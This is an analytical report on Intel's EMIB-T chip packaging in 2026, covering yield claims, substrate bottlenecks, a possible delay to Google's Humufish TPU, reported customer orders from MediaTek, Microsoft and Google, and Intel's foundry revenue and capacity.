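At the end of April 2026, Wccftech's *Intel’s EMIB Hits 90% Yield as Analyst Signals Foundry Breakthrough* put EMIB's yield at 90%. A few days later, TrendForce's *Intel’s EMIB Reportedly Gains Traction at Google, Meta* (2026) repeated the number, along with analyst Jeff Pu's forecast that Google would use EMIB for a tensor processing unit (TPU), Google's own accelerator, due in the second half of 2027. This TPU is reportedly code-named Humufish.

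Both headlines referred only to "EMIB", which Intel has made in volume since 2017. On 3 May another analyst, Ming-Chi Kuo, explained in *Ming-Chi Kuo on Intel's EMIB-T packaging for Google TPU v8e (Humufish)* that the 90% was a validation yield for EMIB-T. After checking with companies in the industry, Kuo called the figure very positive but reasonable given Intel's experience with the older EMIB.

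Intel's benchmark is higher. According to Kuo, Intel compares EMIB's production yield with that of FCBGA, a common type of package in which solder bumps connect the chip directly to the substrate. The industry's FCBGA yield is generally above 98%. TSMC's 2026 yield target for its 5.5-reticle CoWoS also starts at 98%.

Kuo expects raising the yield from 90% to 98% to be harder than reaching 90%. Intel would have to cut failures from ten packages in a hundred to two, and the remaining faults are probably the rare ones. Intel would have to build about 600 packages to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one in 200, while a fault that ruins one in five would very likely show up in the first 15.

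The 90% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many packages Intel tested. If Intel built 50 test packages and 45 worked, the true yield could plausibly be anywhere between 78% and 97%. A test package may also be easier to build than the product. Kuo said some of Humufish's specifications were not yet final, so Intel could not have validated the exact package that Google will order. But a validation yield can also underestimate the production yield, as TSMC's early trouble with Xilinx showed.

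The reported yield didn't improve over the summer. In August, the headline of *Intel offers bonuses to speed up Ohio fab construction* (Hess, 2026) again gave 90% for EMIB-T, and TrendForce, citing Wccftech, reported package yields "approaching 90%". Both could easily be repeating the spring figure.

MediaTek, which designs parts of Humufish with Google, said on its summer earnings call that the EMIB process for its second-generation data-centre chip had already reached a very good yield (Liu, 2026, *Intel EMIB yields hit target, MediaTek eyes 2028 ASIC ramp*). MediaTek is in a better position to know than most analysts, but it also had investors to reassure, and "very good" could equally mean 90% in development or 98% in production.

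The yield Intel needs depends on what else the customer can buy. At the prices used earlier for Rubin, EMIB is cheaper than CoWoS only if its yield is above roughly 94%. A customer that can't get enough CoWoS would probably accept 90%, since the extra scrap costs much less than having no accelerator to use or sell.

Google seems to be watching its costs. Kuo reports that Google asked TSMC how much it could save by ordering the wafers for Humufish's main processor die directly instead of through MediaTek. A low yield could also reduce Google's wafer supply. In May, TSMC was still estimating how many packages Intel would deliver before deciding how much of its scarce wafer capacity to give Humufish. If Intel can package only part of the dies, TSMC would rather use the capacity for another customer.

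### Intel's record with ordinary EMIB

Intel has much more experience with embedded bridges than EMIB-T's development status suggests. Clearwater Forest, one of its server CPUs, has 17 dies and 12 bridges in one package, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly books Intel for more than 3 million TPUs in 2028*. Intel also says it has shipped more than 150 million units using EMIB-M and Foveros, according to *HBM 3사 검증 마친 인텔…AI 대응 첨단 패키징 강화* (권, 2026) in the Korean newspaper ETNews. That total doesn't show how many units failed, or how many had bridges, because it combines two methods.

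Much of this experience should carry over, but Intel has less practice with EMIB-T's vertical connections and with very large packages full of HBM. Tom's Hardware noted that no named outside AI customer had a product in volume production with either EMIB or Foveros in June 2026. According to the site, public approval from SK hynix, or a production result with HBM4 on EMIB-T, would move Intel's packaging from "tested" to "trusted".

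Intel may also need less EMIB for its own products. In August, *Hot Chips 2026* (Schilling, 2026) reported that Intel was dropping EMIB for CPUs while placing great hopes in its foundry business. It looks odd for Intel to sell customers a method that it is dropping from its own processors.

But CPUs and accelerators have different packaging requirements. Most server CPUs use memory modules on the circuit board instead of HBM, so a CPU designer can connect the dies with fewer, faster wires or stack them on a base with Foveros. Leaving out the bridges may save money. The designer of an accelerator with full-width HBM doesn't have these options.

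The change would be a warning about EMIB-T if Intel had made it because too many bridges failed. That is less likely given that Intel put 12 bridges in Clearwater Forest, one of its most advanced products. The more practical concern is that engineers and substrate suppliers learn from making CPU packages in high volume. If Intel's later CPUs don't use EMIB, they will have to learn from customers' accelerators instead, which are larger and contain much more expensive parts. Intel would also have more EMIB capacity to sell, however.

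### Why the substrate may be the harder problem

Kuo warned in May that Humufish's output would depend on substrates as well as on EMIB-T assembly. By August, TrendForce had reported, citing the Taiwanese financial site MoneyDJ, that the substrate supplier Unimicron was working to raise its EMIB yield to an initial target of about 50%. Its yield at the time was presumably lower. Unimicron was also working with two Japanese suppliers, which TrendForce didn't name, to bring EMIB-T to mass production in 2027. The Japanese suppliers' yields may be quite different.

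A 50% substrate yield and a 90% validation yield can both be true because the validation yield counts only packages built on substrates that passed inspection. If a supplier starts 1,000 substrates and half are good, Intel can assemble 500 packages, and at a 90% packaging yield, 450 of them work. Raising the packaging yield to 98% would add 40 working packages, while raising the substrate yield to 75% instead would add 225.

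The substrate yield therefore has more effect than the packaging yield on how many accelerators Intel can deliver. Rejected substrates use up scarce capacity, so a supplier with a 50% yield needs twice as much capacity as one with no rejects to produce the same number of usable substrates. They don't waste any HBM, though. The amount of HBM Intel wastes depends on the packaging yield.

Bridges make substrates harder to manufacture. Seok-Hee Lee, who heads Intel's packaging manufacturing, said the main difficulties with larger packages are warpage, shrinkage of the organic insulating layers, and microbump reliability (李, 2026, *英特尔称已完成三大HBM厂商认证，9倍光罩封装启动生产*).

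Defects can first occur when the factory fixes the bridge in its cavity. If the bridge sits at an angle, or slightly too high or too low, some of the copper connections above it may not reach their pads. With EMIB-T, the same can happen to the connections below it.

The factory then covers the bridge with insulating film, which shrinks as it hardens and pulls the pattern inwards, so the factory has to predict the shrinkage and adjust the pattern in advance. An error of 0.02% moves a feature at the edge of a 120-millimetre package, 60 millimetres from the centre, by 12 micrometres. That is more than a quarter of the distance between bumps spaced 45 micrometres apart. On an 80-millimetre package, the same error would move the edge by 8 micrometres. Each additional layer causes more shrinkage.

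A substrate that passes inspection can still warp during assembly. Intel then loses the whole package, and the failure counts against the packaging yield even though it began in the substrate. In March, TrendForce, citing ETNews, described warpage and yield loss as growing risks as Intel's packages become larger.

Each defect also wastes more of the panel when the substrates are larger. A hypothetical panel 500 millimetres square holds 36 substrates of 80 by 80 millimetres, but only 16 of 120 by 120. If ten defects land on ten different substrates, 26 of the smaller ones (72%) are still good, but only six of the larger ones (38%).

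Yield also depends on the number of bridges in a package. Intel uses 12 in an 80-millimetre package and 20 in a 120-millimetre one, according to 권 (2026), *인텔 "메모리 3사 HBM 검증 완료"…2027년 'EMIB-T' 본격 양산*, on the Korean site iNews24. TrendForce reports more than 38 for the 120 by 180 millimetre package planned for 2028, and ETNews reports more than 200 for a 240-millimetre package that Intel hopes to build later. If faulty bridges were the only reason for rejecting a substrate, a 50% yield with 20 bridges would mean that Intel's supplier embedded each one successfully 96.6% of the time (0.966²⁰ ≈ 0.5). The table shows how the yield would change with the number of bridges.

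| Package (millimetres) | Bridges | Substrate yield at 96.6% per bridge | At 99% | At 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 × 80 | 12 | 66% | 89% | 99% |
| 120 × 120 | 20 | 50% | 82% | 98% |
| 120 × 180 | 38 | 27% | 68% | 96% |
| 240 × 240 | 200 | 0.1% | 13% | 82% |

A process that is barely good enough for a 120-millimetre package would be useless for a 240-millimetre one. But raising the yield of a 20-bridge substrate from 50% to 82% requires the yield per bridge to rise by only 2.4 percentage points, so substrate yield could rise quickly if suppliers find one common cause of failure. Real substrates also fail for reasons unrelated to the bridges, such as a broken copper line elsewhere.

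Repair could save some packages. Lee told reporters that Intel develops repair algorithms with its customers, ETNews reports. These presumably move a signal from a faulty connection to a spare one. This works for an isolated bad wire, but not if the entire bridge is out of position.

### What happened to Google's TPU in October?

Two DIGITIMES articles in October 2026 linked Intel's packaging to a possible delay to Google's next TPU, Humufish (also called TPU v9), but differed on the cause. *Microsoft Maia 300 leads 2nm race, TSMC's US strategy shifts* (Chang, 2026), published on 19 October, described TPU delays under a headline that ended "Intel EMIB-T faces yield challenge". *MediaTek's Google TPU v9 faces potential delay over glass substrate yields* (Liu, 2026), published the next day, cited the substrate in its headline but opened with market reports that Google was revising the chip's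 design.

It matters which explanation is right. A low packaging yield would be a problem on Intel's own assembly line. Bad substrates would be a problem at its suppliers, though Intel's bridges would probably have contributed. A design revision would be Google's decision and could delay the chip even if Intel's packaging worked well.

The word "glass" in the headline is also ambiguous. In the packaging industry, a "glass substrate" usually has a solid glass core instead of the ordinary core of resin and glass cloth (woven glass fibre). Read literally, the headline would mean that Humufish had a glass core. That would be surprising, because Intel presents glass cores as a long-term successor to organic substrates, and Unimicron is expanding its capacity for ordinary ABF substrates to supply AI chips. Glass cloth would fit those plans better, but neither the headline nor any public account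 of Humufish's substrate confirms which is meant. Either way, the headline concerns the substrate yield, so it isn't evidence that Intel's assembly yield had fallen below 90%.

A design revision is also plausible, since Humufish's specifications were still changing in May. The revision could be connected to the substrate problem. If Google moved the processor's bumps or the memory, the supplier would need a new substrate layout and might have to place the bridges differently. Google could also have changed the design to make the substrate easier to manufacture. Blackwell's delay in 2024 showed that one fault can look like a chip problem to one company and a packaging problem to another.

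On MediaTek's 30 October earnings call, chief executive Rick Tsai and finance chief David Ku addressed the rumours about the delay and about EMIB yields. They said the second-generation project for MediaTek's major customer was still on track for mass production in the first quarter of 2028 (Liu, 2026, *MediaTek pins second ASIC project and customer to 2028*). MediaTek also expected faster shipments of the current generation of AI accelerators to help raise its fourth-quarter revenue by as much as 32% (Liu, 2026, *MediaTek raises ASIC outlook as fourth-quarter revenue could jump 32%*).

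MediaTek had already given 2028 as the date on its previous call, so the October reports don't seem to have changed its schedule, though they may reflect an earlier delay. In the spring, both Pu and Kuo expected Humufish in the second half of 2027. Analysts sometimes count from the first shipments while a company counts from mass production, which could explain a gap of a few months. The project may also have slipped between May and the end of July, in which case "on track" in October would have referred to the later date.

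October 2026 was about five quarters before the start of 2028, which left some time to fix a problem. If Intel settles the scope of its tests a year before volume production, as TSMC plans to, Google could revise the design in October and might still meet the date. A second revision in early 2027 would make the date much harder to meet.

The October reports therefore give good reason to worry about substrates, but they are weak evidence of a new problem with Intel's assembly. MediaTek's answer makes a long delay less likely but doesn't rule one out, because MediaTek has a year to go and may still hope to make up lost time.

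### Intel's briefing in December

Intel announced the first batches of its nine-reticle, 120-millimetre package at an online briefing for Asian media on 4 December. Lee, a former chief executive of SK hynix who joined Intel in June, said Intel had validated HBM from all three memory makers for the package. The first customer had handed over a finished design for manufacturing. 快科技's *英特尔EMIB-T封装明年量产 三大厂商HBM验证完成* (2026) adds that Intel was preparing to increase production in 2027.

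Intel has validated HBM from more than one supplier, so a shortage at one of them need not stop production. But the validation covers a class of package, and GeekRadar notes that a finished accelerator still has to pass its own electrical and thermal tests with each memory part. The approval also came from Intel, not SK hynix, so it only partly provides the public endorsement that Tom's Hardware had in mind.

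Lee also said that the yield was above Intel's target for the end of the year and that there was no obstacle to reliability. iNews24 reported this as substrate yield, while 李, writing for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported it as product yield, which would normally mean the share of packages that work. The two accounts are otherwise so similar that they almost certainly describe the same remark. Lee more likely meant substrate yield, because a reporter summarizing the briefing could easily drop the word "substrate" but would have little reason to add it.

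If so, the remark is encouraging about the part of EMIB-T that had looked weakest in August, but how encouraging depends on the target, which Intel didn't give. A supplier could beat a target of 50%, Unimicron's first goal, and still throw away nearly half its substrates. Meeting a target of 80% would produce 60% more good substrates than a 50% yield from the same number of starts.

Intel also didn't name the customer or disclose what share of the 120-millimetre packages worked. 李 concluded that Intel still had to prove that the process was stable and that it could control costs. Lee's statement that no other company had begun producing a nine-reticle package is about size and doesn't show how many of Intel's packages pass the final test.

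Mark Gardner said at the same briefing that Intel had supplied customers with more than 20 test chips in 2026. These let Intel look for faults across a wider range of designs, and let customers check their own layouts before paying for a full production run. But test chips only provide validation yields. Intel's production record starts with the first customer's batches, which can expose faults that the test chips missed. If that customer then has to change a mask, as Nvidia did with Blackwell, it will lose part of 2027 to the delay, even if suppliers have enough good substrates.

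## Which packaging orders has Intel won?

In 2026 two companies, MediaTek and Microsoft, announced that they would use EMIB for new chips. Neither disclosed how many packages it had ordered or what it would pay. The largest reported figure, three million Google TPUs, comes from unnamed sources. Several other companies listed as Intel customers have only tested or considered its packaging.

On MediaTek's earnings call of 31 July, chief executive Rick Tsai confirmed that the company was using EMIB-T for its AI chip programme, according to TrendForce's *MediaTek Advances 400G SerDes on 2nm, Targeting Google TPU v10* (2026). On 18 November, Intel (2026) announced a wider agreement with Microsoft. *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the agreement covers EMIB for "Azure first-party silicon", meaning chips that Microsoft designs for its own cloud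 service.

In June, The Information reported that Google had ordered three million TPUs from Intel. *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs* (James, 2026) treats this as a packaging order for 2028. *Intel's Rumored 3 Million TPU Win For Google Gets Cold Water* (Zafar, 2026) describes two banks' disagreement over what Intel would make. In May, TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Tests Intel EMIB 2.5D Packaging With HBM* (2026) had also linked SK hynix, Meta and Marvell to EMIB.

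| Evidence | Customer and product | Volume | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by the customer or Intel | MediaTek: second-generation AI chip, on EMIB-T | not disclosed | 31 July 2026; mass production planned for early 2028 | TrendForce |
| Confirmed by the customer or Intel | Microsoft: unnamed Azure chip, on EMIB | not disclosed | 18 November 2026; no production date | Intel; Rojas |
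| Confirmed by the customer or Intel | Unnamed customer: first EMIB-T product | first batches | 4 December 2026; higher output in 2027 | 권 |
| Reported from unnamed sources | Google: TPUs, probably Humufish | three million or more | June 2026; for 2028 | James; Zafar |
| Reported from unnamed sources | Customers shared with TSMC: overflow work in Malaysia | not given | August 2026 | TrendForce |
| Under test or discussed | SK hynix: its HBM on Intel's substrates | no order | May 2026 | TrendForce |
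| Under test or discussed | Meta: some future MTIA accelerators | no order | May 2026 | TrendForce |
| Under test or discussed | Marvell: no product named | no order | May 2026 | TrendForce |
| Under test or discussed | Nvidia: no product named | no order | June 2026 | Zafar |
| Speculation | HBM packaging on a large scale in Malaysia | about $1.3 billion of HBM shipped | August 2026 | TrendForce |
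| Speculation | Google: TPU dies made by Intel as well as packaged | not given | June 2026 | Zafar |

Three of these rows may describe a single order, so adding them up could overstate Intel's order book. Analysts widely believe that MediaTek's second-generation chip is Google's Humufish. The unnamed customer in December could also be MediaTek, because the dates fit. In June, Zafar's *MediaTek Says Intel & TSMC Are Crucial Partners For Packaging* quoted a report that MediaTek would finish its EMIB-T design in the last quarter of 2026. Intel said on 4 December that its first EMIB-T customer had finished its design.

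### Was Microsoft the first public customer?

Shilov (2026), in *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*, calls Microsoft the first company to commit publicly to Intel's new packaging technology. That claim is wrong if it covers all outside companies, because Tsai had confirmed MediaTek's use of EMIB-T three and a half months earlier.

In the much narrower wording that Rojas reports, Microsoft is the first company to announce that it will use EMIB for Azure first-party silicon. Only Microsoft designs those chips, so no other company could have been first.

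MediaTek is designing its chip for an unnamed customer and confirmed its choice of packaging on its own earnings call, while Microsoft will use its chip itself and made its announcement jointly with Intel. It is fair to call MediaTek the first company to confirm EMIB-T and Microsoft the first cloud company to announce EMIB for its own chips.

金融界's *微软与英特尔达成长期合作，Azure自研芯片将采用EMIB封装* (2026) notes that Altera's programmable chips already used EMIB. Intel owned Altera at the time but has since sold a controlling stake.

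Microsoft and Intel have both confirmed their agreement, but they didn't disclose the chip, price, quantity or production date. Microsoft's first two Maia accelerators used TSMC's CoWoS-S, according to 金融界, and TSMC makes the compute die of Maia 300, which Microsoft introduced in October. If a later Maia moves to EMIB, Intel could do the packaging while TSMC continues to make the wafers.

The chip may not be an accelerator. 권 says the agreement covers Microsoft's AI chips, but "first-party silicon" could equally mean a server CPU. The companies also mentioned EMIB without specifying EMIB-T. A CPU without HBM would still be a good order for Intel, but would do little to relieve the shortage of accelerator packaging.

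On the day of the Microsoft announcement, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, disclosed a first outside customer for 18A, Intel's newest process for making chips. The order is for wafers, not packaging. Tan also said 18A's yield had reached 70%, but didn't explain how Intel measured it. That figure isn't a packaging yield either, although it appeared in the same headlines as EMIB.

The table leaves out Amazon and Cisco because it is unclear whether either has ordered EMIB. 권 lists Amazon's cloud division and Cisco among Intel Foundry's customers, next to Microsoft, but gives no product, date or packaging method for either. Intel Foundry also sells wafers and other kinds of packaging, and the two companies may have ordered one of these instead.

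### How firm is Google's order?

JPMorgan called The Information's report "a storm in a teacup" and said that TSMC was still making the TPU's dies, with the compute die on its 2-nanometre process and the input-output die on its 3-nanometre process. In the bank's view, Intel would only package them. It also saw little evidence that Google or other designers had chosen Intel as a backup for making dies.

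Analysts at Citi said most investors took the report to be about packaging, but their Taiwan semiconductor analyst, Laura Chen, thought the order could also include Intel's foundry and design services.

JPMorgan is probably right. In May, Kuo described TSMC as still deciding how much wafer capacity to give Humufish, which would make little sense if Intel were making the dies. Moving the compute die to an Intel process would also require a new physical design, a much larger job than changing the packaging. JPMorgan's objection makes the order less valuable to Intel but no less likely, and JPMorgan itself treated the packaging work as already known.

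The figure of roughly three million units is less well supported. James and TrendForce both repeat it as a report, and neither quotes Google confirming it. Liu (2026), in *Google, MediaTek embrace advanced packaging diversification*, wrote in August that Google's TPU "was confirmed" to use EMIB, although Tsai had confirmed only MediaTek's own programme. The link to Google is very likely correct, but it comes from analysts and the press.

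An analyst report from Fubon, a Taiwanese financial group, put Google's 2028 orders for TPU v9 at 12 to 15 million, TrendForce reports. If that figure and the three million are both right and cover the same family of chips, Intel would package 20% to 25% of them, and Google would need TSMC or another packager for the rest.

According to a June report from a Goldman Sachs conference, MediaTek said its next programme would use "only EMIB-T". MediaTek denied the report and said it had added Intel as a supplier so that it could offer packaging from both TSMC and Intel, according to Zafar. Tsai confirmed in July that Intel was part of the programme, but did not confirm that it was the only packaging supplier.

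According to an article Nenni posted in *Could Google's Next TPU Shift Back to TSMC?*, TSMC is also trying to win back the TPU with its 14-reticle CoWoS-L, and faster development has improved its chances. The article adds that the industry widely believes this TPU is Intel's only meaningful outside packaging product for the next two to three years. If so, losing it would leave Intel with very little packaging revenue from accelerators in that period.

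That risk has probably fallen since. If MediaTek was the customer that finished its EMIB-T design by December, it would have to redesign the chip to go back to CoWoS, and would then struggle to reach mass production in early 2028. It could more easily order fewer packages from Intel, or design a separate version for TSMC.

### Companies that have tested or considered EMIB

In May, SK hynix was testing its HBM on substrates with embedded bridges that Intel had supplied. According to TrendForce, it was also looking at suppliers of materials and components for future mass production. SK hynix sells memory to companies that design accelerators, so its tests don't bring Intel accelerator orders. But they help SK hynix design memory that survives packaging better, and they remove an obstacle for Intel's customers. By December, Intel said it had validated HBM from SK hynix and both of its rivals.

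A TrendForce article citing the Korean outlet Chosun Biz describes Meta's position inconsistently. It first lists Meta with Google as a major client for EMIB, then says Meta is considering it for some future MTIA chips, Meta's own accelerators. Only the second description names a product, and it falls short of an order. Meta has developed several generations of MTIA with the chip designer Broadcom. MediaTek hopes to compete for that work after 2027, and if it wins, Intel could have another route to Meta.

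Marvell was "reviewing" EMIB in May. MediaTek was on the same list and confirmed its choice less than three months later, so a review can turn into an order. Marvell has not made a similar statement since.

JPMorgan's summary of The Information's report lists Nvidia among the large chip designers the article discussed. Nvidia has closer ties to Intel than the other companies in this group. In their prepared remarks for the January earnings call, Intel's chief executive and finance chief reported that Nvidia's $5 billion investment in Intel had closed (Tan and Zinsner, 2026, *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments*). The two companies are also developing a server CPU that connects directly to Nvidia's accelerators. Neither the investment nor the CPU project is a packaging order, though they make one easier to imagine.

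Google also works with Intel outside packaging. Intel announced a long-term server chip agreement with Google in April, and a deeper collaboration with Google Cloud on using AI inside Intel in July. Neither announcement confirms the TPU order, though someone who saw only the headlines could think so.

### Intel's backlog and revenue

Intel doesn't publish its packaging revenue separately. The closest figure is external foundry revenue, which covers everything its manufacturing business sells to outsiders, including wafers. The table shows this figure alongside what Intel told investors about packaging. The sources for January, April and July are Tan and Zinsner's prepared remarks for that month's call. The sources for October are Blackwood (2026), *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results*, and Martin (2026), *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand*.

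| Results for | External foundry revenue | Intel's comments on packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 (22 January) | $222 million | Customers want to raise production from the second half of 2026 |
| First quarter of 2026 (23 April) | $174 million | Backlog has grown; "committed demand" will start to become revenue in 2027 |
| Second quarter of 2026 (23 July) | $293 million | EMIB-T backlog is growing; customers will raise production in 2027 |
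| Third quarter of 2026 (29 October) | about $400 million (estimate) | A shortage of substrates for EMIB is limiting output |

The October estimate comes from subtracting sales between Intel's divisions from Intel Foundry's revenue. Intel Foundry had revenue of $6.7 billion, which includes sales to other parts of Intel, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026). Blackwood gives $6.3 billion for sales between Intel's divisions, which the company removes from its group total. If nearly all of those were foundry sales, outside customers paid about $400 million, though rounding alone could move that figure by $100 million either way.

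Packaging accounts for only part of this. Zinsner attributed the January figure to projects for the US government and to Altera, whose purchases began to count as external revenue after Intel sold its controlling stake. None of the figures shows that customers had already begun paying Intel large sums to package accelerators.

"Committed demand" is the strongest phrase Intel has used, and it suggests that customers have made promises. "Backlog" normally means orders a company has accepted but not yet filled, although Intel hasn't explained what it counts as backlog. Intel said its expansion in Malaysia would help meet the committed demand, which adds some support to that claim. According to the Taiwanese magazine Wealth, Intel had also begun placing large equipment orders for EMIB by May.

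But Intel didn't give a dollar value for the backlog or mention prepayments from packaging customers in any of the three sets of prepared remarks. Blackwood's and Martin's accounts of the October results contain no such figures either. A prepayment would be better evidence than a backlog, because a customer who cancels may lose the money. Without a disclosed prepayment or the contract terms, outsiders can't tell how much a customer would lose by leaving.

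Zinsner's larger numbers are for future business. In April, according to the article Nenni posted, he said Intel had once expected packaging to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year and now saw demand worth billions. In July he called packaging one of several multibillion-dollar opportunities "in the not-too-distant future", but that opportunity may include customers who haven't signed anything.

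Google's reported order could account for much of that sum, depending on the price. Bernstein estimated in February that packaging a million AI chips with EMIB-T would earn Intel close to $1 billion, so three million would earn it about $3 billion. But that is around $1,000 per chip, and Bernstein also put the cost of EMIB at only a few hundred dollars. At $300 each, three million packages would bring in $900 million. The higher figure may include an expensive substrate or reflect a larger package.

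Intel's expected start date has also moved. In January, Tan said customers wanted production to rise from the second half of 2026, but in April and July Intel gave 2027. The first batches in December mean Intel did start in 2026, but probably with much less output than those customers had wanted.

### Does TSMC's overflow already go to Malaysia?

In August the Taiwanese newspaper Economic Daily News reported, citing unnamed sources, that some of TSMC's late-stage packaging work was going to Intel's operations in Malaysia. The work was for large customers the two companies share. Analysts then pointed to trade data as support. About $1.3 billion of HBM had gone to Malaysia, while shipments to Taiwan had fallen below $3 billion, and the analysts believed that only Intel could attach HBM to processors on a large scale in Malaysia (TrendForce).

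$1.3 billion of HBM would be a very large amount for Intel to be using, and is at least 30% of the combined shipments to Malaysia and Taiwan. It would supply about 450,000 accelerators at Epoch AI's estimate of $2,900 of HBM in each B200, or about 85,000 at Bernstein's 2027 price for the HBM4 in a Rubin.

Intel's external foundry revenue fits 85,000 accelerators better than 450,000, but it doesn't rule out the larger number. If Intel earned $1,000 per package, 85,000 accelerators would bring in $85 million and 450,000 would bring in $450 million, which is more than its entire external foundry revenue in either the second or the third quarter. At a few hundred dollars per package, even the larger volume could fit within those totals.

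The order of assembly is a more serious problem. If Intel were only mounting TSMC's finished CoWoS modules on substrates, the memory makers would still send the HBM to Taiwan, and it would reach Malaysia inside the modules. HBM that goes straight to Malaysia suggests that someone there is attaching it to processors, or plans to.

Intel could do that with EMIB-T, but it described production as just beginning in December. It could also use Foveros-S, its counterpart to CoWoS-S. That would be a plausible way to take overflow from TSMC, but the August report named no product, customer or packaging method.

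There are several other possible explanations for the shipments:

- Intel or a customer may have been building up stock for 2027. Zinsner said in July that Intel was securing supplies of memory, though not specifically HBM.
- The memory may have passed through Malaysia on its way to another country, or gone there for storage or testing.
- The customs category may include other kinds of memory along with HBM.
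- Another packager in Malaysia may have started to work with HBM without the analysts knowing.

Test packages could also explain some of it, but they are unlikely to account for anything close to $1.3 billion. The stock explanation has a weakness too, because HBM is scarce and expensive, and its owner would be leaving it idle for months. A single shipment figure isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. TrendForce doesn't report the period the figure covers or whether shipments stayed at that level, both of which would help.

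Intel's announcements in October and December didn't settle whether it is packaging overflow from TSMC. Its third-quarter results didn't separate packaging from other foundry sales, and at the December briefing it discussed its own EMIB-T customers but not the overflow. The unnamed sources may be right that Intel does some of this work, but the trade data add little support for their claim and don't show that Intel was already packaging accelerators in large numbers.

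### Why customers are turning to Intel

The shortage of CoWoS is the best-supported explanation for Google's order. James wrote in June that TSMC's lines were sold out through 2027 and that EMIB was the only credible second source. Google's growth makes the problem worse. Industry estimates put its 2025 TPU shipments at two to three million, so a plan for 12 to 15 million in 2028 would be four to seven and a half times as many. That growth would give Google a reason to look for a second packager even if it were happy with TSMC.

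Cost probably matters too, though this is less certain. Kuo expects Google to watch EMIB-T's yield closely because Google competes with Nvidia on cost. If EMIB saved $700 per package, as in the earlier comparison, Google would save $2.1 billion on three million TPUs. If Intel charges about $1,000, Google would save nothing, since CoWoS costs no more than that. Google and MediaTek presumably know the price, but outside estimates differ by a factor of three or more.

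Package size may have been the original reason for choosing Intel. According to the article Nenni posted, many in the industry believe TSMC lost the TPU because its largest planned package was 9.5 reticles. Intel's first EMIB-T package holds about nine reticles of silicon. That much silicon would barely fit within TSMC's old limit, because an interposer also needs room for the gaps between chips. If Humufish is the product in that package, size was a good reason to choose Intel. It became a weaker reason when TSMC added a 14-reticle package to its plans, although that package won't arrive until 2028.

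The same article quotes an executive familiar with MediaTek as saying that the decision was never purely technical. Bargaining power is another plausible motive. A customer with a working alternative can ask TSMC for more capacity or a lower price, and TSMC reportedly sped up its work on larger packages after it lost the TPU order. MediaTek says it wants to offer both suppliers' packaging, which is consistent with seeking bargaining power but equally consistent with simply wanting more supply.

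Microsoft has said less about its reasons. The joint announcement mentioned flexibility in combining chips and the manufacturing scale that AI requires, and the reference to scale suggests that capacity was a consideration. The agreement also gives Microsoft several years of supply of Intel's Xeon server CPUs, including the next generation. Three weeks earlier, Martin had reported Tan's disappointment that Intel couldn't meet demand for those CPUs. Microsoft may have agreed to try EMIB partly to secure Xeons, which would make the packaging commitment look less like a judgement on CoWoS, but this is only an inference from the agreement's terms and timing.

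US production is a weak explanation for either order. None of these accounts gives it as the customer's reason, and the expansion Intel linked to its committed packaging demand is in Malaysia. Tan's November remarks about the importance of a resilient foundry supply concerned the 18A wafer customer.

None of these accounts attributes an order to low yields at TSMC. TrendForce says that EMIB's simpler structure improves yield and reduces warpage, but that compares the two designs rather than reporting that TSMC is losing packages. The yield concern raised in connection with Google is whether Intel's will be high enough. The August report of overflow to Malaysia appeared alongside TSMC's yield figure of more than 98%.

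Yield could still be part of the argument about size, because a designer choosing a nine-reticle package might have doubted that TSMC could make it reliably by 2027. No customer has said so publicly, and no one has reported such doubts at Google or MediaTek.

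## How much would Intel's packaging add to the supply of AI chips?

Intel hasn't published how many packages it can make in a year, so the best available guide is the reported order for three million Google TPUs in 2028. That order would add three million accelerators to the world's supply only if there were enough of the other parts, above all HBM.

### Intel's plants and partners

Intel's main American packaging site is in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, where it has been expanding since early 2024. TrendForce reports that two plants there, Fab 9 and Fab 11X, were the first to mass-produce Intel's 3D packages, which stack chips vertically. This experience is a poor guide to how many accelerators the site could package, because mounting HBM beside a large processor on an EMIB-T substrate is a different process.

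Intel's newest capacity is in Penang, Malaysia. 권 reports that the advanced packaging plant there was 99% built by the December briefing. PG18, a new back-end plant, started up in 2026 and will officially open in January. Intel also plans to spend about $2.7 billion on equipment and automation in Penang over two years, starting in 2027. New machines take time to install and qualify, so much of that money will come too late to raise output in 2027.

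Intel's spending of $1.35 billion a year would equal 11% to 23% of what TSMC budgeted for packaging, testing, mask making and smaller items in 2026. Intel would need to spend little of that on bonding machines. At the 2022 speeds given earlier, five to ten thermocompression machines running 6,000 hours a year could bond three million accelerators. Even if today's larger packages took ten times as long, the machines needed would cost at most about $125 million. Testers and substrates are more likely to limit Intel's output.

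TrendForce's *2026 Outlook* (2026) lists Korea as a third place where Intel is adding capacity. Intel shares the work there with the assembly contractor Amkor. According to TrendForce, ASE's chief operating officer, Tien Wu, has said that ASE can buy substrates and do the assembly and final testing for customers who choose EMIB-T. Intel's own floor space therefore doesn't strictly limit EMIB-T output, but there are no published volumes for either contractor.

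Intel hasn't given a date for volume production with HBM at any site. It plans to increase total EMIB-T output in 2027, after the first batches in December 2026. MediaTek said in October that it was on track for mass production in the first quarter of 2028. If MediaTek is the first customer, most of the extra packages will arrive in 2028.

### Three million packages compared with the total

MediaTek helps to design two Google TPUs, TPU v8t (code-named Zebrafish) and TPU v8e (Humufish). Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (April 2026) forecast that their shipments would rise from about 400,000 units in 2026 to nearly five million in 2028. Counterpoint expected mass production of Humufish to begin in late 2027 at the earliest, slightly before the date MediaTek has since given.

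Five million would be 26% of all custom accelerators shipped for AI servers, which implies a total of about 19 million, excluding GPUs. Three million Humufish would be roughly 16% of that total. Counterpoint's later forecast, which covers both custom accelerators and GPUs, averages 26 million a year over five years. Intel's three million would be about 12% of that average.

The five million TPUs already include those Intel would package. Counterpoint's forecast depends on Google and MediaTek getting enough CoWoS capacity and on EMIB-T reaching a sufficient yield. If Intel delivered none of the three million and TSMC had no capacity to package them instead, only about two million TPUs would be left.

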